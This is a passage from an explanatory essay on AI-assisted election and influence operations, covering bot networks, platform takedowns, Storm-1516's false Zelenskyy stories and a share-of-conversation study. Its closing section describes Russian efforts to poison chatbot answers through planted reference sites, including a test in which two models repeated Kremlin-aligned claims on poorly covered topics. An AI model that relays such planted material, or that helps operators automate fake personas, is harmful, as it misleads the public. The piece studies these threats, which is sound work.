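The method should work less well on the American network. Its replies covered whatever their targets were discussing, so many would reduce to little more than support for Trump, which tens of millions of real people share. Linvill said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that bots were still a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics. He also said that journalists often ask him whether an account is a Russian troll, and "It's usually just a jerk". When so few accounts are fake, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a test catches 90 percent of the fakes but also flags 5 percent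 of the real ones. It will flag 90 fake accounts and 495 real ones. An attacker loses almost nothing by posting a bad reply, but a platform that acts on this list silences more than five real people for every bot.

Borrowed accounts are even harder to detect. Linvill thought the Rwandan posts clearly broke X's rules, but the people behind them were real. Warren had hopes for partial verification, in which people prove one fact about themselves, such as having an email address at an American university, without revealing who they are. This would expose a Russian posing as a single mother from Baltimore, but it wouldn't stop a real Rwandan from pasting in ChatGPT's posts at work.

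Defenders also need access to millions of posts, while an attacker needs only some accounts and a model. X had made that access much harder to get since Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and Linvill no longer had anyone there to email. The Hub had expensive monitoring software and a large grant, but it also had to hand over its emails to a congressional committee investigating such research, as The Tiger reported. Languages other than English add another difficulty. The Rwandan network was already posting in Kinyarwanda in 2024, and Dartmouth's *Working to Combat Propaganda in Overlooked Languages* (2026) describes a project to detect propaganda in that language.

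Even a correct detection usually comes late. Warren cited work by Wack showing that fact-checks take, on average, three or four times as long to appear as false claims take to get about 75 percent of their spread. X also acted late, removing many of the fake American accounts only after NBC News asked about them, more than eight months after the first one had posted. In Rwanda, nearly all the accounts remained active after the Clemson report. One of them later posted AI-generated images attacking the presidents of South Africa and Congo, according to Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified*.

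Warren described how an operator can suppress a topic by appearing to promote it. Platforms look for fake accounts that are pushing a topic, and hide the topic when they find them, so the operator can create an obviously fake network that promotes the topic to get it hidden. Warren had seen this several times, including once on Pinterest, which removed a topic entirely.

His claim is therefore more accurate about what the technology can do than about what defenders achieve with it. Warren was aware of this difference. He said attackers already had strong incentives to invest, and that Western countries needed to invest similarly in defence, where he thought the returns were clear.

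### The autumn forecast and what followed

Warren had predicted wider participation, and events that autumn partly supported his prediction. The network described in *Digital Yard Signs* was already running when he spoke, and its output had begun to rise that month. Thomas found at least several dozen more AI-run accounts supporting Trump shortly before election day. Students at the Media Forensics Hub found a small group of AI-assisted accounts posing as models, jewellery sellers and artists, and described them in a report listed on the Hub's *Creative Inquiry* page.

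This is not full confirmation, because researchers had not established who ran Thomas's network or the one with the kittens, so "non-state" remains an inference. The comparison with 2022 was also an easy test, because ChatGPT came out three weeks after that year's midterm elections. And the big state operations don't seem to have posted more when text became easier to produce. According to Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their posts during 2024–2026, and the number of accounts showed no major increase.

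The Russian campaign Linvill knew best mostly kept to its old methods, although he had expected surprises. In a report covered by Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024), the Hub found that Storm-1516 and similar groups had shifted their attention from Ukraine to Harris. In October Linvill traced a fake video about ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, to the campaign. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that he recognised the account that had posted it, the divisive subject, the use of actors and the style. His doubts about deepfakes had held up, although the video was a staged scene rather than the edited real footage he had worried about in June.

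After the election, Warren told Poynter that a handful of people could now do the whole job in a couple of days, thanks to "everything from email and automatic payments systems to AI". He had told Axios in October that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters. He didn't want people to be "too scared" of AI disinformation yet, but he considered it a real concern and warned NBC News that the people using it were only starting to learn how.

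Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that generative AI did not have the outsized effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. This counts against the more alarming forecasts of that year, but not really against Warren's, since he had predicted more participants, not a different result. In February 2025 he and Linvill wrote that Russian operations had changed their tactics but not their message that the West should abandon Ukraine. They opened with a video that a pro-Russian account posted two days after the election, in which men in Ukrainian uniforms shot and burned a mannequin in a Trump T-shirt.

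Nobody knows how many AI-run networks were active in autumn 2024, because researchers mostly find them by chance or through tips. In July 2025, NBC News' *A MAGA bot network on X is divided over the Trump-Epstein backlash* revealed a previously unreported network of more than 400 accounts that had backed Trump before the election. The network drew attention when Trump's supporters split over the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within one minute, the same account urged one user not to judge the attorney general too harshly and told another that the attorney general should perhaps resign. A later study of what appears to be the same network counted over 1,360 accounts, about 80 percent of them created in September and October 2024, according to The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration*. A quarter of the posts appeared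 at more than 200 words a minute, faster than almost anyone can type.

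## Audience and distribution in the campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Linvill thought that genuine voices rarely took up planted stories, and Warren doubted that AI-written posts alone would sway many voters. Neither man says so, but these remarks and their case studies together imply that AI has helped campaigns write posts much more than it has helped them get those posts seen and repeated. If that is right, campaigns that rely on easily produced posts from new accounts should mostly reach few people, and those that reach many should have found their audience some other way.

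### Bots that almost nobody saw

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), X thought 200 of the accounts could "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Their posts argued that AI data centers strain the electricity grid and raise household bills. X did not say how many people had seen the posts.

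Linvill searched for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, and none had any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

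Most people who see a post don't react to it, so posts with zero engagement may still have had readers. But Linvill was probably close to the truth, because each account had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. He thought X had probably acted before the accounts could gather a following. The case is evidence both that early suspension works and that AI-made posts don't attract readers by themselves. It also covers fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and X has not explained what the other 199,800 were doing. Renée DiResta, who used to examine networks that Twitter had taken down, recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that a crucial part of the job was finding out whether anyone had paid attention.

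Linvill connected the posts to a campaign OpenAI had already described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Its operators wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and had ChatGPT produce English comments and comic strips, which fake accounts posted beside links to real local news. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. To reach an audience, a work report they uploaded to ChatGPT recommended building trustworthy Facebook personas around daily life, having the accounts interact with one another, and buying advertisements. OpenAI found no evidence that the data center campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

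Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on this propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centers. Linvill's check is useful partly because it came from outside the industry. Americans also had their own reasons for objecting to data centers, and a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 percent opposed new ones in their area.

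Low engagement is not always a failure, though. In July 2025, Linvill told NBC News that the accounts in an AI-run pro-Trump network, which had begun contradicting itself over the Epstein files, were "not really there to get engagement". They were there "to just be occasionally seen in those replies", he said in the remarks, which Futurism quoted. The name *Digital Yard Signs* reflects the same reasoning, which makes views a better measure than likes. If the "several dozen" views that Linvill and Warren reported for a typical reply meant 30, the 2024 network's 130,000 posts had about 4 million views in all. That total includes repeat views, so fewer people than that saw the posts. Futurism noted that posts in the 2025 network did not get many views either.

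Other cases are better evidence of how operators use AI than of who reads the results. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *A New Brood*, described AI-assisted accounts that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and commented on each country's politics and culture. They judged that the network very likely came from China and inferred the use of an LLM from the coordinated messages and the structure of the text. X suspended the network, which had 130 accounts, according to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026). An LLM seems particularly useful for this work because the operator would otherwise have needed writers who could pass as natives of three countries.

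AI can also help an operator join a conversation that has already started. In 2025 Linvill spotted a network on X and referred it to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes more than 50 AI-enabled profiles that called for regime change in Iran and timed their posts closely to Israel's airstrikes on Evin Prison in Tehran. Millions of people were already following the war, so the operator had to reach them but did not have to create interest in the subject.

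*Cheap Tricks*, a 2025 review by Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, broadly supports the Clemson picture. Graphika thought researchers had been right to see a risk of more convincing campaigns, but called their expectations "largely overstated". The AI material it reviewed often had poor grammar, broken text, stiff synthetic presenters or profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. Judging by engagement, the campaigns reached few real users.

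Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, disagrees with Graphika about quality. Its data from X for 2024 to 2026 suggest that Russian and Chinese operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to publish more. Graphika reviewed campaigns that investigators had already exposed, which favours careless ones, while Two Six trained software to find accounts that nobody had yet attributed. Neither pattern holds everywhere. Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly published far more after it switched to AI, and readers found it no less credible. Poor grammar is a weak basis for predictions because newer models make fewer grammatical mistakes. The shortage of readers may last longer, since better grammar does not give a new account followers.

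### Campaigns that began with an audience

Some operators spent months gaining followers before they needed them. Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, identified at least 62 accounts affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. One group posted in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile, while the other posted in English and claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland. When the US and Israel went to war with Iran in late February, the accounts "completely pivoted" to footage of Iranian strikes, Ella Murray of the Hub told Euronews (2026).

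Linvill told PolitiFact that Iranian campaigns create their accounts "by hand", work them into particular online communities and then use the influence they gain. The Russian troll factory had done much the same a decade earlier. He was describing how operators set up accounts, which doesn't rule out their using AI to write the posts. The patient approach didn't guarantee a huge response. The Jerusalem Post counted 59,403 original posts on X and "thousands" of reposts, and said the accounts had potentially reached millions of users. Potential reach usually means everyone who could have seen a post, so far fewer people may have actually seen one.

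An operator who doesn't have time to build an audience can take over or rent one. In *Hungary for more?*, Murray, Linvill and Warren traced an operation aligned with Storm-1516 that attacked the opposition leader Péter Magyar and his party, Tisza, before Hungary's election in April 2026. It used fabricated news outlets, influencers who were probably paid, and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. Defense One (2026) reported that 36 of these were TikTok accounts with between 10,000 and 80,000 followers each. Until January they had posted only advertising and promotional material. Together they had at least 360,000 followers, while the data center bots had almost none. Some of the 360,000 may have been fake or counted more than once because they followed several accounts.

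EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, still judged in *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) that Russian campaigns had limited reach there compared with domestic actors. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, reported in *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* that Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms but got less engagement. It blamed staged and repetitive material. If a governing party with a national network of friendly media could not gain attention by publishing more, a foreign operator with an LLM will probably find it hard too.

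Storm-1516 has had more success elsewhere. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 of its campaigns against Armenia, with stories ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals, and found that they had reached millions of social media users. The network can also benefit when prominent people repeat its stories without payment. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), US vice president JD Vance did so. These cases show that false stories can spread widely, but counts of views or famous sharers don't measure how much of the public conversation those stories take up.

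### The yacht story and the share of conversation

In *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026), Warren, Linvill and their Clemson colleague Camille Saucier studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each alleged that Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife had made a luxury purchase, such as yachts, a Bugatti, a French vineyard or Cartier jewellery.

These stories were convenient to study because they contained words that people had hardly ever used about Zelenskyy before. Few posts had mentioned him together with a yacht, and it is difficult to discuss the yacht story without using the word. The researchers could therefore calculate

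share = posts mentioning Zelenskyy and a yacht / all posts mentioning Zelenskyy

Suppose 500,000 posts mention Zelenskyy in an ordinary week and 100 of them, or 0.02 percent, also mention a yacht. The following week the false story appears, and 45,000 of the 600,000 posts that mention Zelenskyy also mention a yacht, or 7.5 percent. Because the measure is a share, it does not rise merely because Zelenskyy is in the news. The measure is also close to prominence as *Paths to Influence* defines it.

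In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview published on December 6, 2026, Warren explained the practical advantage of counting posts. X has made it expensive to collect the text of millions of posts, but marketing software will still count posts that contain given words, which was enough for most of the study. The researchers compared the counts for the week of each story's release and the four weeks after it with the average for the four weeks before.

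They also used Google Trends to get a similar ratio for searches. To check whether the false stories had merely replaced other accusations of corruption, they had an LLM read 40,000 randomly chosen posts about Zelenskyy and label any that supported or implied the claim that he was corrupt. The table gives the average before release, then the change from that average in percentage points.

| Period | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
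|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

All three increases in the week of release are statistically significant. After that, the only significant differences from the earlier average are in the keyword share one week later and the search shares one and two weeks later. Speaking to Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill rounded the main result to 8 percent and said any marketing company would be proud of it.

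X averaged about 75,000 posts a day about Zelenskyy, so 7.6 percent of a typical week's total is roughly 40,000 posts. The searches suggest that much of this activity came from real people, since bots posting on X would not explain why Google users began looking up Zelenskyy and Bugattis. The results were similar or larger when the researchers removed posts by the fifth of users with the fewest followers. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, had also found no widespread use of bots in its study of 77 Storm-1516 stories, and found that paid influencers did most of the spreading.

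Each story faded quickly, and the campaign kept up the pressure by releasing another. Warren and colleagues estimate that the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption by about 10 percent over the full 78 weeks. That share was itself about 10 percent, so the increase was roughly one extra post in every hundred about Zelenskyy. They also suggest that if Storm-1516's other stories did equally well, the campaign influenced 7 to 10 percent of the conversation on its chosen topics over the period. This second estimate depends heavily on that condition, because the 11 stories were only 17 percent of the campaign's known output. Researchers are also less likely to notice a story that nobody repeats. Some stories did fail, such as the Azov story of November 2023, which had only a few dozen English-language posts.

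The corruption figure is less reliable than the keyword figure. The LLM was given only the text of each post, and it missed 42 percent of the posts that human coders had labelled as alleging corruption, though 87 percent of the posts it flagged were correct. The calculation also assumes that nothing else made people talk about corruption that week. If Storm-1516 timed its stories to arguments in Washington over aid to Ukraine, some of the increase in corruption posts might have come anyway, though those arguments can't easily explain a sudden increase in mentions of Cartier.

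None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. Earlier studies of the Russian troll factory found no effect on attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues don't dispute those results, but they argue that comparing people who saw a troll's post with people who didn't misses everyone who heard the story second-hand. They also think a campaign can succeed without persuading the public. Legislators pay attention to what their supporters discuss, so a politician who sees constant talk of Ukrainian corruption may conclude that voters care about it. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and called aid to Ukraine "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war in our country's history". She was already hostile to that aid, however, so the story gave her an example to cite but perhaps didn't influence her position.

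The study also does not measure what AI contributed. The researchers used an LLM to classify posts, but they did not compare stories that Storm-1516 made with AI to stories it made without it. The influencers would have been useful with or without AI, and they may not have been expensive. A CNN report that Warren and colleagues cite describes a pro-Trump influencer who said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. At 40 cents a post, the labour cost in the earlier example from Musser's model, the same money would buy 250 handwritten posts. An operator with no followers would do much better to pay the influencer, because AI makes the 250 posts cheaper but doesn't give them the influencer's audience.

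### Could AI supply the audience too?

This argument depends on the assumption that winning an audience requires human labor. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may weaken that assumption. Agents could in principle build followings as the troll factory's staff did, but for thousands of personas at once. Unlike the American bots of 2024, they could also keep up a friendly conversation for weeks. If agents did this slow work, which made "Melanie" valuable, AI would cut the cost of distribution as well as writing.

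There are early signs of such automation. The operators OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. This had not yet brought them an audience. But investigators mostly learn about campaigns that make mistakes, and Futurism raised the possibility that more competent operators were already running undetected AI networks. The low engagement of known bots is therefore only limited evidence of how undetected ones perform.

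Warren believes AI also helps defenders, which could partly offset the advantage it gives campaigns. A platform could use it to look for personas that keep steering conversations the same way. *Paths to Influence* suggests another limit on that advantage. In its model, an idea's prominence is relative, so if the supporters of equally strong ideas all double their efforts, none of the ideas gains. Cheap agents would therefore help a campaign most if its rivals did not have them. This is less reassuring for a journalist or a small activist group than for a political party, which can afford to respond.

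Chatbots are a more immediate problem, because they can pass a planted story directly to a reader. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was publishing falsehoods mainly to influence chatbots' answers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reported on leaked documents from a Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency. The documents describe a planned network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape the answers people get from chatbots and search engines. If such a plan worked, a site like DC Weekly would be worth running even if hardly anyone visited it.

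The method works best on subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered. GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on such subjects for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70 percent of them repeated contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that share its line. GDI chose subjects with gaps in coverage, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. It also doesn't measure how many people ask about these subjects.

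The Google results make this more worrying because they show that a laundered story, such as the one about the yacht, can prompt people to search for more information. In the first hours, the planted pages may be almost the only ones on the subject, and a chatbot that relies on them could confirm the story to someone trying to check it. Fact-checkers usually respond later, and they covered nearly all of the 11 Zelenskyy stories, often quickly. But if chatbots repeat enough planted stories before then, they will be doing the layering, and the operator won't have to pay an influencer to do it.
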